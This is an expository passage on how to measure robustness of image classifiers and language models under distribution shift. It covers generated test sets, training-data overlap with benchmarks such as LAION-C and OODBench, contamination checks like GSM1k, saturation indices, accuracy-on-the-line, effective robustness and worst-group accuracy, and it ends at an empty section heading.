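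A classifier that fails on a generated image of a fox in snow may be reacting to traces left by the image generator rather than to the snow. But these traces don't necessarily mislead a network when it classifies animals, even if it could be trained to detect them. CLIP was about 94–96% accurate on the unselected ImageNet-D pictures, which suggests that the traces did little harm to its accuracy.

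Testers can measure this effect with an unshifted baseline from the same generator. The total change from real photographs to generated, shifted pictures splits into two parts:

A(real) − A(generated, shifted) = [A(real) − A(generated, unshifted)] + [A(generated, unshifted) − A(generated, shifted)]

The effect of a generated shift is best measured by comparing accuracy on generated images with and without it. In CNS-Bench, ResNet-50's accuracy falls from 91% at scale 0, where no shift is applied, to 72% at scale 2.5, a loss of 19 percentage points. The model scores 80.2% on real ImageNet validation photographs, so using those as the baseline would make the loss look like only 8 points. The generated images are easier partly because they cover 100 classes instead of 1,000 and have passed a filter. Even with the generated baseline, the loss might not come from the intended shift alone, because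 a strongly scaled adapter could add new generation artifacts as well as more snow.

Human labels address a different part of the objection because they show whether the object is still recognisable. For ImageNet-D, workers checked the final images. Dünkel and colleagues had people test their filter and check a sample of its output.

The most direct way to check generated test images is to compare them with real shifted data, though such data is often scarce. Dünkel and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on OOD-CV, a set of real photographs that includes bad weather, and tested it on both real and generated weather. Its accuracy on generated images stayed around 95% up to scale 1.5 and then declined, but remained above its accuracy on the real photographs, which was 70.3% for snow, 66.2% for rain and 62.5% for fog. They suggest that the real photographs are also smaller, noisier or partly hidden,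 which makes them harder for reasons other than weather. The comparison can't rule out that generated snow is milder than real snow. The fog figure comes from only 24 photographs, so its standard error is about 10 points.

Friedman and Chowers (2024), in *Control+Shift*, avoid the gap between real and generated pictures by using one generator for both training and testing. In one of their designs, the training pictures come from half of a sphere in the generator's latent space, and the test pictures come from the same half rotated by a chosen angle. They define the intensity of the shift as the share of the test region that lies outside the training region. At 45°, a quarter of the test region is new, so the intensity is 0.25. Accuracy fell as the intensity grew, even though the pictures looked much the same to people. Traces left by the generator cannot explain the drop, since the training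 pictures contain them too. But a rotation in latent space does not correspond to a real-world change such as snow or a new scanner, so these results are more useful for studying classifiers in general than for predicting how one will perform in a particular place.

### What generators and filters leave out

A generated test cannot reveal failures on pictures that the generator never produces. Suppose the generator can produce the kinds of picture that make up 90% of the photographs a classifier will be used on. A classifier that is right on all of those and wrong on the rest would score 100% on the generated test and 90% in use. Generated pictures are easy to detect, which suggests that they never exactly match real photographs. If so, the gap between the two scores could be much larger.

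Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk (2026), in *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?*, proved that the gap between a classifier's error rates on generated and real data can approach the worst possible value even when the two distributions are very close by a standard measure of distance. They then used 32,200 pictures, made by four current generators as counterparts to ImageNet photographs, to deliberately construct an extreme case in which a classifier had an error rate of at most 0.5% on the generated pictures and 99.25% on the real ones. Ordinary classifiers behaved much better, and their errors on the two kinds of picture rose and fell together. A generated test is therefore reasonable evidence about an ordinary classifier, but a good score alone cannot guarantee good performance on real data.

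A test set can have many images and still have narrow coverage. CNS-Bench has 192,168 images but uses only 50 random starting points for each of its 100 classes. The adapter has no effect at scale 0, so all the images are variations on at most 5,000 originals. A margin of error that treats the images as independent would therefore be too small.

*Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (2026), a review, describes work by van Breugel and colleagues in which synthetic test data improved estimates of model performance on minority subgroups. Testers most need extra examples for these subgroups, but a generator also has the fewest real examples of them to learn from.

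The models used to filter the pictures also introduce bias. CNS-Bench's filter relies on CLIP and DINOv2, so it tends to keep pictures that these models can connect with the class. The ten most robust classifiers in the study, measured by relative corruption error (the increase in errors under shift, compared with AlexNet's), are all versions of CLIP or DINOv2. They may really be more robust, since they were trained on far more varied images than most of the others, but the benchmark cannot separate that advantage from the filter's influence. ImageNet-D is biased against CLIP, because it keeps only pictures that its selection models misclassified, and three of those four models were versions of CLIP.

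Object detectors used as filters can also remove valid but difficult pictures. Sivakumar and colleagues show a rejected picture in which a dragonfly is hard to make out against a turtle. The picture would have been a useful test if a person could still find the dragonfly. If people labeled a random sample of the rejected pictures as well as the accepted ones, the results would show how many useful tests a filter discards.

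## Checking that a test set is still outside the training data

Hendrycks and colleagues' results with Instagram images showed that whether a test set is out-of-distribution (OOD) depends on the model's training data, so a test set can stop being OOD without changing. The web is full of drawings, blurred snapshots and heavily compressed images, and none of these is new to a model trained on hundreds of millions of web pictures. Developers who gather training data from the web may also collect published test sets.

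Outsiders often can't check, because most developers of leading models keep their training data secret, so researchers have worked with public substitutes. The main one for images is LAION-400M, a collection of about 400 million captioned web pictures. Anyone can use it to train a version of CLIP, the model that matches pictures with captions. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) found that 3.1% of the drawings in ImageNet-Sketch have near-copies in LAION-400M, compared with 0.04% that have near-copies in ImageNet's training set.

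### Removing test-like images and retraining CLIP

CLIP recognises drawings far better than networks trained only on ImageNet. Mayilvahanan and colleagues asked how much of this advantage came from training pictures that closely resembled the test pictures. They measured resemblance by cosine similarity, which is 1 when a CLIP model represents two pictures identically. CLIP was right on up to 69% of the test drawings that had a near-duplicate in LAION-400M, but on only 35% of those whose closest match had a similarity of 0.38. Objects that people draw often may also be easier to recognise, which could explain some of this difference, so the researchers changed the training data and trained CLIP again.

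1. For each test image, find its similarity to the closest picture in ImageNet's training set.
2. Remove every LAION picture that is more similar to the test image than that.
3. Train CLIP from scratch on the remaining pictures and test it.

They started with a deduplicated version of LAION, about 200 million pictures, and added ImageNet's training photographs. To match ImageNet-Sketch in this way, they removed 8.3 million pictures, about 4% of the total. CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch then fell from 50.2% to 44.8%. A network trained only on ImageNet, with the same accuracy on ordinary photographs, would be expected to score about 14%. CLIP therefore kept about 85% of its advantage, which shrank from about 36 points to 31. On ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, cartoons and other renditions, the same procedure lowered accuracy from 72.9% to 69.5%.

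Close copies of the test images evidently explain little of CLIP's advantage. But the procedure removed a drawing of a dog only if it closely resembled one in the test set, so dogs drawn in other ways stayed in the training data, as did drawings of cats.

### Removing a whole visual style

The next step was to take out all the drawings. For *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024), Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues labelled 19,000 random LAION pictures and 12,000 test pictures as natural, rendition or ambiguous. A rendition was any picture with flat or simplified textures, such as a sketch or cartoon. They then trained classifiers to sort the rest of LAION, with thresholds strict enough that each style label was correct about 98% of the time. This produced about 57 million natural images and 16 million renditions. Using the same classifiers, they found that at least 6.4%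 of the pictures left after the 2023 removals, more than ten million, were still renditions.

The table compares CLIP models trained on three sets of about 57 million pictures each. The scores are averages over five natural and seven rendition test sets. The researchers had also removed pictures in the wrong style from these test sets.

| Training pictures | Accuracy on natural images | Accuracy on renditions |
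|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Random web pictures | 37.0% | 39.6% |
| Natural images, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |

CLIP lost more than half of its accuracy on renditions when its training data contained none. The relative loss was about as large with training sets of only 4 million pictures. The natural-only set also lacks the ambiguous pictures, which make up about 64% of LAION under the strict thresholds. Their absence doesn't explain the drop, because adding renditions alone restored the accuracy (bottom row).

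The two experiments suggest that CLIP can do well on the test drawings without training on near-copies of them, as long as its training data includes many drawings. A test set can therefore pass a search for duplicates and still resemble the training data. CLIP does learn something about drawings from photographs, since 17.8% is well above chance, and models trained on more photographs needed fewer renditions to reach a given score. The 17.8% may be slightly too high, because a classifier that is right 98% of the time could let about a million other pictures into the natural set.

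This kind of check is hard to apply elsewhere. Each training run took several days on four or eight specialised processors, even for a model that is small by current standards, and only the company that owns a commercial model can retrain it on filtered data. The check also requires a style that people can define. This is difficult even for drawings, since it is unclear whether a photograph of a tattoo should count, and ImageNet-A's photographs have nothing obvious in common except that a particular network failed on them.

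### LAION-C: distortions meant to be rare on the web

Testers can also use changes that the training data is unlikely to contain. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) designed six artificial distortions for *LAION-C* to replace those of ImageNet-C.

| Distortion | What it does to the picture |
|---|---|
| Mosaic | Replaces each tile with another picture of similar average colour |
| Glitched | Shifts blocks sideways and pulls the colour channels apart |
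| Vertical lines | Redraws the picture in short coloured line segments |
| Geometric shapes | Covers it with 150 to 1,000 circles, squares and stars |
| Stickers | Covers it with 100 to 1,200 small patches of other photographs |
| Luminance checkerboard | Makes the squares of a grid alternately lighter and darker |

The photographs come from ImageNet's validation set, sorted into 16 broad classes such as dog, boat and bottle so that people could take the same test. Each class has 273 photographs, and each photograph appears under all six distortions at five intensities, making 131,040 pictures. Li and colleagues tested 58 image models, along with GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

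The LAION-C paper gives three arguments that its dataset is further from web data than ImageNet-C. One is that a search of LAION for the names of ImageNet-C's corruptions easily found similar pictures. This is good evidence that ImageNet-C's corruptions are not outside the training data, but the paper doesn't report the same search for LAION-C's own distortions. That search might also find similar pictures, because photo mosaics and glitch effects are established styles of digital art, and a public tool for making glitched pictures inspired the paper's code.

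Models also do much worse on LAION-C than on ImageNet-C, but this is weak evidence that LAION-C's distortions are new to them, since a distortion can also be hard because it destroys information. No model could classify photographs painted entirely black, whatever it had trained on. At the highest intensity, LAION-C's stickers cover about 92% of the object. Li and colleagues also chose distortions that models found challenging and raised the intensity until either people or a standard vision transformer scored no better than chance, so they built in much of the difficulty. A new distortion can also be easy, so a high score doesn't show that a model has seen it before. One model scored 98.6% on the luminance checkerboard, which may mean that it had seen such pictures or only that it coped well with them.

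The best of the three arguments is a direct comparison of image features. The Fréchet inception distance, computed with features from a CLIP model, was about 70 between LAION and LAION-C and about 40 between LAION and ImageNet-C. This measure doesn't depend on how accurately models classify the images. But it compares the means and covariances of whole collections, so it can't show that a kind of picture is absent. If one picture in a thousand in LAION-400M were a photo mosaic, a model could learn from 400,000 mosaics that would hardly affect the distance. LAION-C is probably less familiar to web-trained models than ImageNet-C, but nobody has shown that it is entirely new to them.

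### Can people and models solve LAION-C?

To find out whether the distorted pictures still contain enough information to be classified, Li and colleagues fine-tuned one large vision transformer, ViT-H, on more than 336,000 ImageNet training photographs with the same distortions. They also tested 19 students in a darkened room. Each student classified 600 pictures, with 2.5 seconds to look at each one and two more seconds to click an answer. The figures below are percentages correct, averaged over the five distortion intensities. "Best model" means the best of the 18 for which the study lists full scores.

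| Distortion | Average person | Best person | Best model | ViT-H before fine-tuning | ViT-H after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 50.8 | 58.0 | 53.6 | 45.2 | 80.6 |
| Glitched | 71.0 | 78.7 | 78.2 | 69.8 | 96.8 |
| Vertical lines | 43.6 | 55.3 | 58.2 | 51.2 | 93.6 |
| Geometric shapes | 34.3 | 40.4 | 81.0 | 64.4 | 89.8 |
| Stickers | 29.1 | 35.7 | 53.4 | 24.6 | 67.4 |
| Luminance checkerboard | 53.1 | 63.4 | 98.6 | 88.2 | 97.8 |

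The gains from fine-tuning show that most of the distorted pictures can be classified. The exact gain on stickers is uncertain, because the study's results for the five intensities average 45% before fine-tuning and 61% after, which doesn't match the figures in the table. At the highest intensity, the fine-tuned model got only 14.3% of the sticker pictures right, when guessing would get about 6%, so pictures at that level may be close to impossible to classify. Li and colleagues say the fine-tuned model probably relies on features that a person would not use. They ran the experiment to check the test, and they don't recommend this fine-tuning as a way to make models robust.

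The best models matched or beat the best people on most of the distortions. Averaged over all six, the top model scored 67.5% and the best human results 55.2%. Each student apparently saw only two of the distortions, so the best human result on each one is the best of about six people on 300 pictures, with a standard error of nearly three points. The differences on mosaic, glitched and vertical lines are too small to mean much, but the models' leads on the other three are far too large to be due to chance. The time limit may have lowered people's scores.

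Beating people on these pictures doesn't require seeing as people do. Li and colleagues measured how often a model and a person were right or wrong on the same pictures, using

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the observed rate of agreement and p_e is the rate expected by chance. If a model and a person are each right 60% of the time, they will agree on 52% of pictures by chance (0.6² + 0.4²). If they actually agree on 70%, κ is 0.18 / 0.48, or about 0.38. No model in the study went much above 0.45. Li and colleagues suspect that some models identify heavily covered objects from the bits of background that remain visible. In that case, a high score on stickers partly measures how well a model uses the scene around the object, which could be a spurious feature in another setting.

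These models date from 2025 or earlier. LAION-C has been public since then, so newer models would need the same check, even though the dataset's makers ask developers not to train on it.

### OODBench and the charge of circularity

*OODBench* (Lin, Bai and colleagues, 2026) uses other models to determine which items count as out-of-distribution (OOD). Lin and colleagues count an object as OOD if it has little to do with the main subject of the picture or appears in an unusual form. The benchmark has about 40,000 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a picture contains a clock. Its photographs come from four public collections, two of everyday scenes and two of streets, in which people had already labelled the objects.

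To find such objects, they used CLIP and BLIP-2, two models that score how well a picture x matches a caption c. An object is flagged if its score is below 0.05 or if the name of some other object scores higher. If both models flag it, the item goes into the hard set, and if only one does, into the easier set. People then inspected a sample. The justification comes from information theory. A perfectly trained contrastive model gives the score

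f(x, c) = τ · log[p(x, c) / (p(x) p(c))] + b(x)

where τ is a constant and b(x) depends only on the picture. The logarithm is large when the picture and the caption occur together much more often than chance would predict. A low score therefore indicates a weak association in the data that the scoring model learned from, which need not be the data that the tested model learned from.

GPT-4o answered 92.0% of the ordinary questions correctly but only 65.1% of the hard ones, where guessing would get 50%. Gemini's accuracy fell from 91.1% to 63.5%. The charge of circularity is that Lin and colleagues picked items that some image-and-text models handle badly, found that others do too, and attributed this to unfamiliar data. ImageNet-A's makers selected photographs in a similar way but described them as adversarial examples.

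Lin and colleagues offer several statistical checks in reply. For 50 open models with documented training data, they searched the text that accompanied each picture in training for the names of flagged objects. For 49 of the 50, they could be confident that the name appeared for no more than 5% of the flagged objects. But this check used pictures from COCO, a standard photograph collection, and included only models trained on COCO, so the models had already seen those pictures. If the caption of a party photograph doesn't mention the clock on the wall, the clock counts as OOD under this check, even if the model has learned about clocks from many other pictures.

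The flagged objects came from COCO's training pictures, but the benchmark uses COCO's validation pictures, so Lin and colleagues also compared the flagged items from the two sets and found them statistically equivalent. This is to be expected of two parts of the same collection filtered by the same rule, and it doesn't show that either part is OOD. If anything, it suggests that the benchmark's pictures resemble ones that many models trained on.

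The training data for GPT-4o and Gemini is secret. The evidence that it excludes the test set is that both models' accuracy fell about as much as that of two open models. The drop is real, since none of 2,000 random reshufflings of the labels produced one as large. But critics would call it circular to infer from a drop in accuracy that the data is unfamiliar.

Replacing the scoring models with similar ones changed accuracy on OODBench's flagged items by at most about two points, so the results don't depend on using CLIP and BLIP-2 specifically. But all the scoring models learned to match pictures with text, so they may share weaknesses. Lin and colleagues also collected objects that were hard for a conventional object detector. Only 206 of OODBench's 5,079 hard COCO items were among them, and the models that lost the most accuracy on the detector's hard cases tended to lose less on OODBench,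 so the two sets capture different kinds of difficulty. OODBench seems to be a useful test of whether models detect minor or odd-looking objects, but these checks don't establish that such objects lie outside the models' training data.

### Test questions in the training text

For language models the main worry is contamination, meaning that test questions, or close versions of them, were in the training data. A contaminated model may answer from memory, and its score is then weak evidence of how it would do on new questions. Anyone with access to the training text can search it for the questions, but an exact search misses paraphrases, translations and forum posts that discuss the solution. The training text of most commercial models is unavailable.

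A tester can work around this by writing a new test that matches the old one and comparing the scores. Researchers at Scale AI did this in 2024 with GSM1k. They had people write over a thousand new school word problems to match GSM8K in style and difficulty. No model could have memorised the new problems, so an unusually large drop from the old set to the new one suggests contamination. Some model families showed such drops, while the leading models of the time showed little or none.

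The size of the drop depends on how good the model is. Suppose a model can solve a share a of the problems by itself and has memorised a share m of the old ones, regardless of their difficulty. It will score a on the new test and m + (1 − m)a on the old one, so the expected drop is

m(1 − a)

If a model has memorised 30% of the old test and can solve 80% of the problems without memorisation, its score will drop by 6 points on a new test of equal difficulty. If it can solve 97%, the drop will be only 0.9 points. With 1,000 questions in each test, the standard error of the difference is about 1.8 points for the weaker model and 0.8 for the stronger one, so the comparison would probably miss contamination in the stronger model. A small drop is evidence against contamination only if the test is still hard for the model.

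The new problems may also be slightly harder than the old ones. To check this, a tester can include a model whose training ended before the old test was published. Any drop in that model's score must come from difficulty or chance. Comparing several models also helps. If one drops by ten points and another of similar ability doesn't drop, harder questions are an unlikely explanation.

### Do private test sets last longer?

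A new test stays new only until it is published, which is a reason to keep it private. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, looked at whether privacy also delays saturation, the point at which a test can no longer separate the best models. They studied 60 text benchmarks and compared the scores of the top five models on each. If s₁ is the best score and s₅ the fifth best, their saturation index is

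S = exp(−R²), where R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

and SE is the standard error of the difference. The index is close to 1 when the scores are too close together to tell apart. By this measure 29 of the 60 benchmarks were highly saturated (0.7 or above).

That count depends heavily on how Akhtar and colleagues calculated the standard error. They treated a test with n questions as if it had only √n, so that very large tests would not dominate the results. For a test with 1,000 questions on which the best model scores 95% and the fifth best 90%, the index is about 0.56, which they class as moderate saturation. With the full 1,000 questions in the formula, it would be practically zero. When they recalculated the index using full question counts, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same class, although their order changed little. The ranking of benchmarks is therefore more trustworthy than the claim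 that nearly half are saturated.

They found no meaningful difference between public and private benchmarks and concluded that hiding the test data doesn't prevent saturation. But only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, too few to rule out a large effect. Age and size were the most consistent predictors of saturation in their joint analysis, with older and smaller benchmarks more saturated, though the trend with age alone was modest and not statistically significant.

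Saturation is also a different problem from contamination. If models really get better at arithmetic, their scores will bunch together near the top on private arithmetic tests as well as public ones. A private test will then be saturated, but its scores will still reflect ability, whereas high scores on a public test might reflect memory. The study therefore gives no reason to publish test questions. Akhtar and colleagues recommend larger tests, regular updates and rotating hidden subsets. Regular updates would also help with contamination, provided that testers report scores on new and old questions separately.

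## Turning test scores into a measure of robustness

The two obvious measures of robustness are accuracy on shifted data and the drop from accuracy on ordinary data, and they can rank the same models differently. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of one classifier that gets 80% of ordinary test images and 75% of shifted ones right, and another that gets 90% and 76%. The second is more accurate on the shifted images, but its accuracy drops by 14 points, compared with 5 for the first.

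Accuracy on out-of-distribution (OOD) data mixes robustness with general ability, because a better model tends to score higher on every test set. The drop in accuracy from the original test set to the OOD one can make a poor model look robust. A program that guesses at random among ten classes is right 10% of the time on both, so its accuracy doesn't drop. To separate robustness from ability, testers need to know how much accuracy a model of a given quality normally loses.

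### Accuracy on the line

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour methods and random forests to large neural networks. They tested each model on in-distribution (ID) and out-of-distribution (OOD) data and plotted the two accuracies against each other. For many shifts the points fell close to a line, so a model's ID accuracy predicted its OOD accuracy well.

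The line is straight only when the accuracies are rescaled. Miller and colleagues converted each accuracy p to its probit, Φ⁻¹(p), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. This turns 50% into 0, 84% into about 1 and 97.7% into about 2. On this scale, a rise from 90% to 95% counts for nearly three times as much as a rise from 50% to 55%, which makes sense because the rise from 90% to 95% halves the errors.

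The table gives R², the share of the variation in the models' OOD scores that the line accounts for.

| Training data | Shifted test data | R² | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a re-collected test set | 0.997 | 1,060 |
| CIFAR-10 | Artificial fog | 0.990 | 790 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 0.996 | 219 |
| Satellite images up to 2013 | Satellite images from 2016 onwards | 0.984 | 162 |
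| Camera traps, models pretrained on ImageNet | New cameras | 0.881 | 66 |
| Camera traps, models trained from scratch | New cameras | 0.536 | 63 |

In further experiments, changing a model's settings, training time or amount of ID training data moved it along the line but not off it.

Miller and colleagues list the camera traps among their precise trends, but an R² of 0.536 leaves almost half the variation unexplained. R² also depends on how widely the models differ in accuracy. If ID accuracy runs from 30% to 95%, a line can fit the whole range well but still poorly predict which of two models at 94% and 95% will do better on shifted data.

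They offer a simple theory of why lines appear. Suppose the examples of two classes form two round clouds of points, and the shift moves the centres closer together by a factor α, widens the clouds by a factor γ and adds a small push in a random direction. For any linear classifier, when the data has many dimensions,

Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) ≈ (α / γ) × Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy)

With α = 0.7 and γ = 1, a classifier with 90% ID accuracy should score about 82% on the shifted data, and one with 95% should score about 88%. This result holds only if the push is unrelated to the classifier. If an attacker picks the direction after seeing the classifier, the line can disappear, so ID accuracy is a poor guide to robust accuracy under attack.

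Some real shifts also show no linear relationship between ID and OOD accuracy. On Camelyon17, a dataset of tumour slides from five hospitals, models with 95% ID accuracy scored anywhere from about 50% (chance) to 95% at the new hospital. For CIFAR-10 images with ordinary Gaussian noise, R² was only 0.44. When Miller and colleagues gave the noise the same covariance as the images, R² rose to 0.93, as their theory predicts.

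A tester can check whether OOD accuracy rises linearly with ID accuracy before labelling any OOD data. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) measures how often two models give the same answer, which requires no labels. If agreement on OOD data rises linearly with agreement on ID data across pairs of models, accuracy should follow the same line, and the tester can estimate a model's OOD accuracy from its ID accuracy. This pattern was found in experiments, so a labelled sample is still worth having when mistakes would be serious.

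### Effective robustness

Taori and colleagues use the line as a baseline. They fit it to models trained without any special measures for robustness, which gives a function β that predicts OOD accuracy from ID accuracy. The effective robustness of a model f is the amount by which it beats the prediction:

ρ(f) = OOD accuracy − β(ID accuracy)

They fit the line to logits, which stretch the scale much as probits do. The logit of an accuracy p is ln(p / (1 − p)). Suppose the fit for some shift is

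logit(OOD) = 0.9 × logit(ID) − 0.8

A model with 80% ID accuracy has a logit of ln 4 = 1.386. The fit gives 0.9 × 1.386 − 0.8 = 0.448, which converts back to 61% accuracy. The table applies the same fit to three invented models.

| Model | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy | Drop | Predicted OOD accuracy | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 68% | 12 | 61% | +7 |
| B | 90% | 76% | 14 | 76% | 0 |
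| C | 60% | 45% | 15 | 39% | +6 |

Model B has the best OOD accuracy, but only because it is a better model in general. The drop from ID to OOD accuracy is also misleading, because it shrinks as models improve, even if they become no more robust. According to the fit, a standard model loses 19 points at 80% ID accuracy but only 9 at 95%. Relative mean corruption error, which subtracts clean errors, has the same problem.

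Model C shows why effective robustness alone is not enough for choosing a model. If a developer made C by altering a standard model with 80% ID accuracy and 61% OOD accuracy, the alteration raised effective robustness by 6 points but lowered OOD accuracy by 16 points. Taori and colleagues call the change in OOD accuracy relative robustness, and they want a useful method to improve both relative and effective robustness. In their tests on video frames, networks trained to resist small perturbations averaged 6.7 points of effective robustness, but the ResNet-50 versions averaged −8.5 points of relative robustness.

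In 2020 results from 204 ImageNet models, training on much more data was the main source of effective robustness on re-collected test sets, but the gains were small. The best cases were 1 to 2 points above the line, and one network trained on 300 million images was slightly below it. CLIP's advantage of about 36 points on ImageNet-Sketch is also effective robustness and is far larger.

But effective robustness is meant for comparing models trained on the same ID data, and CLIP's training data also included many drawings. For current models whose training data is secret, nobody outside the company can tell which test set belongs on the ID axis.

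The baseline can also fail. ImageNet-A contains only photographs that ResNet-50 got wrong, so networks weaker than ResNet-50 score close to zero on it, while stronger ones improve steeply. Taori and colleagues therefore had to fit two separate lines. A line is also unreliable outside the range of the models used to fit it. The fit above predicts 6% for the program that guesses among ten classes, but random guessing would score 10%, giving it an effective robustness of +4 percentage points.

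### When higher ID accuracy goes with lower OOD accuracy

A spurious feature can make the line slope downwards. Suppose a classifier can tell foxes from deer either by the animal's appearance, which gives the right answer for 80% of photographs wherever they were taken, or by the background, which gives the right answer for 90% of photographs from the first forest. The table shows the accuracy of classifiers that use the background for different shares of photographs, chosen at random, and the animal's appearance for the rest.

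| Share decided by background | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy if the background is right 10% of the time | OOD accuracy if the background is right 85% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Half | 85% | 45% | 82.5% |
| All | 90% | 10% | 85% |

In the third column the two species have swapped habitats, and the classifier with the best ID accuracy is the worst on the shifted data. In the last column the background has become only slightly less reliable. It still predicts the species better than the animal's appearance does, so relying on it raises accuracy on both tests and the line slopes upwards.

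Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, looked for downward slopes in Camelyon17. They made 1,000 models by taking ten networks that differed only in their random seed and retraining the last layer of each with ten new seeds, stopping after one to ten passes through the data. For nearly every network, the versions with higher ID accuracy tended to have lower OOD accuracy, although the ID scores covered a narrow range. They then used a training method that pushes copies of a model to rely on different features. These copies covered a wider range of scores, and the downward slope became obvious. They also found inverse correlations, of varying strength, on four of five other datasets.

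Earlier studies missed the pattern partly because of how they chose models. When Teney and colleagues pooled all ten networks and kept only the versions trained for the full ten passes, the downward slopes disappeared and the points formed a vertical band. Differences between networks hid the trade-off within each one. Comparing many architectures does not solve this, because different architectures often learn to rely on similar features.

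The slope was clearest in models trained with an unusual method, so these results show that such trade-offs are possible but are weaker evidence that developers often encounter them. However, Koh and colleagues encountered one on Camelyon17 just by choosing settings using data from the training hospitals.

In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) go further and call most of the popular OOD datasets they audited misspecified for testing whether models rely on spurious features. They derive the conditions under which a shift exposes this reliance and show that accuracy on the line disappears under those conditions, but it persists in these datasets. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a case that such a dataset would miss. Many X-rays of collapsed lungs show a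 chest tube inserted after the diagnosis. A classifier that looks for the tube would miss untreated patients but still score highly at another hospital where most patients also have tubes.

This criticism applies only if the tester wants to know about spurious features. If backgrounds in the second forest indicate the right label 85% of the time, a test that rewards using them will predict performance there correctly. The test becomes misleading when someone treats it as evidence about a third forest. Salaudeen and colleagues suggest building more demanding tests by looking for real-world events, such as a pandemic, that break an association.

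### What an overall score can hide

Models with higher in-distribution accuracy may do better on an out-of-distribution dataset as a whole but worse on many of its examples. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) searches for such examples with a method called OODSelect.

1. Train hundreds or thousands of varied models on the ID data and record each one's ID accuracy.
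2. Record which OOD examples each model gets right.
3. Search for a subset of a given size on which OOD accuracy has the lowest possible correlation with ID accuracy.
4. Measure the correlation again with models not used in the search.

The table gives the largest subset they found with a correlation of −0.3 or lower.

| Dataset | OOD examples | Largest such subset | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
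| Toxic comments (CivilComments) | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Tumour slides, fifth hospital | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| Camera traps (Terra Incognita) | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| Objects in different artistic styles (PACS) | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

For the chest X-rays, the correlation was +0.86 over the whole set and −0.60 on the subset of 55,000. The correlation stayed strongly positive on random subsets and was near zero on the most frequently misclassified examples, so general difficulty does not explain the result. The pattern also held, though more weakly, when the models in step 4 had different architectures from those used in the search.

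*Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, from MIT EECS, reports that some of the best models at one hospital were the worst on up to 75% of patients at another. This result is easy to misread, because average accuracy can fall across a group of patients even when most of them are no worse off. For example, if models with higher ID accuracy do equally well on 45,000 of the X-rays and worse on 10,000, their average accuracy on all 55,000 falls. A correlation also shows the direction of a change but not its size. Wrong labels could account for some of the 10,000, since in a yes-or-no task a model that gives the true answer more often will match wrong labels less often.

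Salaudeen and colleagues also tested general vision-language models without training them on the ID data. The models' accuracy on the selected subsets rose with their accuracy on the ID data, with correlations from 0.62 to 1.00. The researchers do not take this as evidence of robustness, because both sets may be new to these models, or both may have been in their training data. The subsets are most useful for testing models trained on the same ID data.

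### Worst-group accuracy

If testers know which feature may be spurious, they can divide the test set by that feature and report worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on the group where the model does worst.

The best-known test of this kind is Waterbirds, from *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues made it by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto pictures of land or water. The model has to classify each bird as a waterbird or a landbird, and the two labels and two backgrounds make four groups. In training, most waterbirds appear on water and most landbirds on land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land.

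That group makes up 1.2% of the training mix, so a model could misclassify every bird in it and still average 98.8% accuracy. The table gives Sagawa and colleagues' results for a ResNet-50 trained in the usual way, to minimise average error, with three different ways of limiting the training.

| How training was limited | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Default settings, trained until it fitted every training image | 97.3% | 60.0% |
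| Strong penalty on large parameters | 95.7% | 21.3% |
| Stopped early | 93.8% | 6.7% |

Average accuracy differs by 3.5 points and worst-group accuracy by more than 53. The two measures can also move in opposite directions. On a test of hair colour in celebrity photographs, the penalty raised average accuracy from 94.8% to 95.8% but lowered worst-group accuracy from 41.1% to 37.8%.

The worst group is often the smallest, which makes its score imprecise. If a model gets a share p of n examples right, the Wilson method gives this 95% interval for its true accuracy, with z = 1.96:

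[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

| Examples in the group | Measured accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 60% | 39–78% |
| 50 | 60% | 46–72% |
| 200 | 60% | 53–67% |
| 1,000 | 60% | 57–63% |

*Group Distributionally Robust Knowledge Distillation* (2023) notes that the Waterbirds test set has a different mix of groups from the training set. If the mix were the same, only about 68 of the 5,794 test images would show waterbirds on land, and a score of 60% on that group would have a confidence interval of 48–71%. The test set has many more of these images because Sagawa and colleagues broke the link between bird and background in it. Testers who collect real data usually can't do this and have to find more examples of the rare group.

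Using the lowest score among many small groups also makes a model look worse than it is. Suppose a model is 80% accurate on each of ten groups, and the tester has 50 examples of each. Chance alone will make the scores vary, and the lowest will be about 71% on average. A second sample from the lowest-scoring group would show whether the weakness is real.

Worst-group accuracy is still an average within a group. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed the mix of species inside the smallest Waterbirds group. The training method PDE slightly beat the paper's own method on the original test, but its worst-group accuracy dropped by about 35% on the changed one.

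### Benchmarks that disagree about the best method

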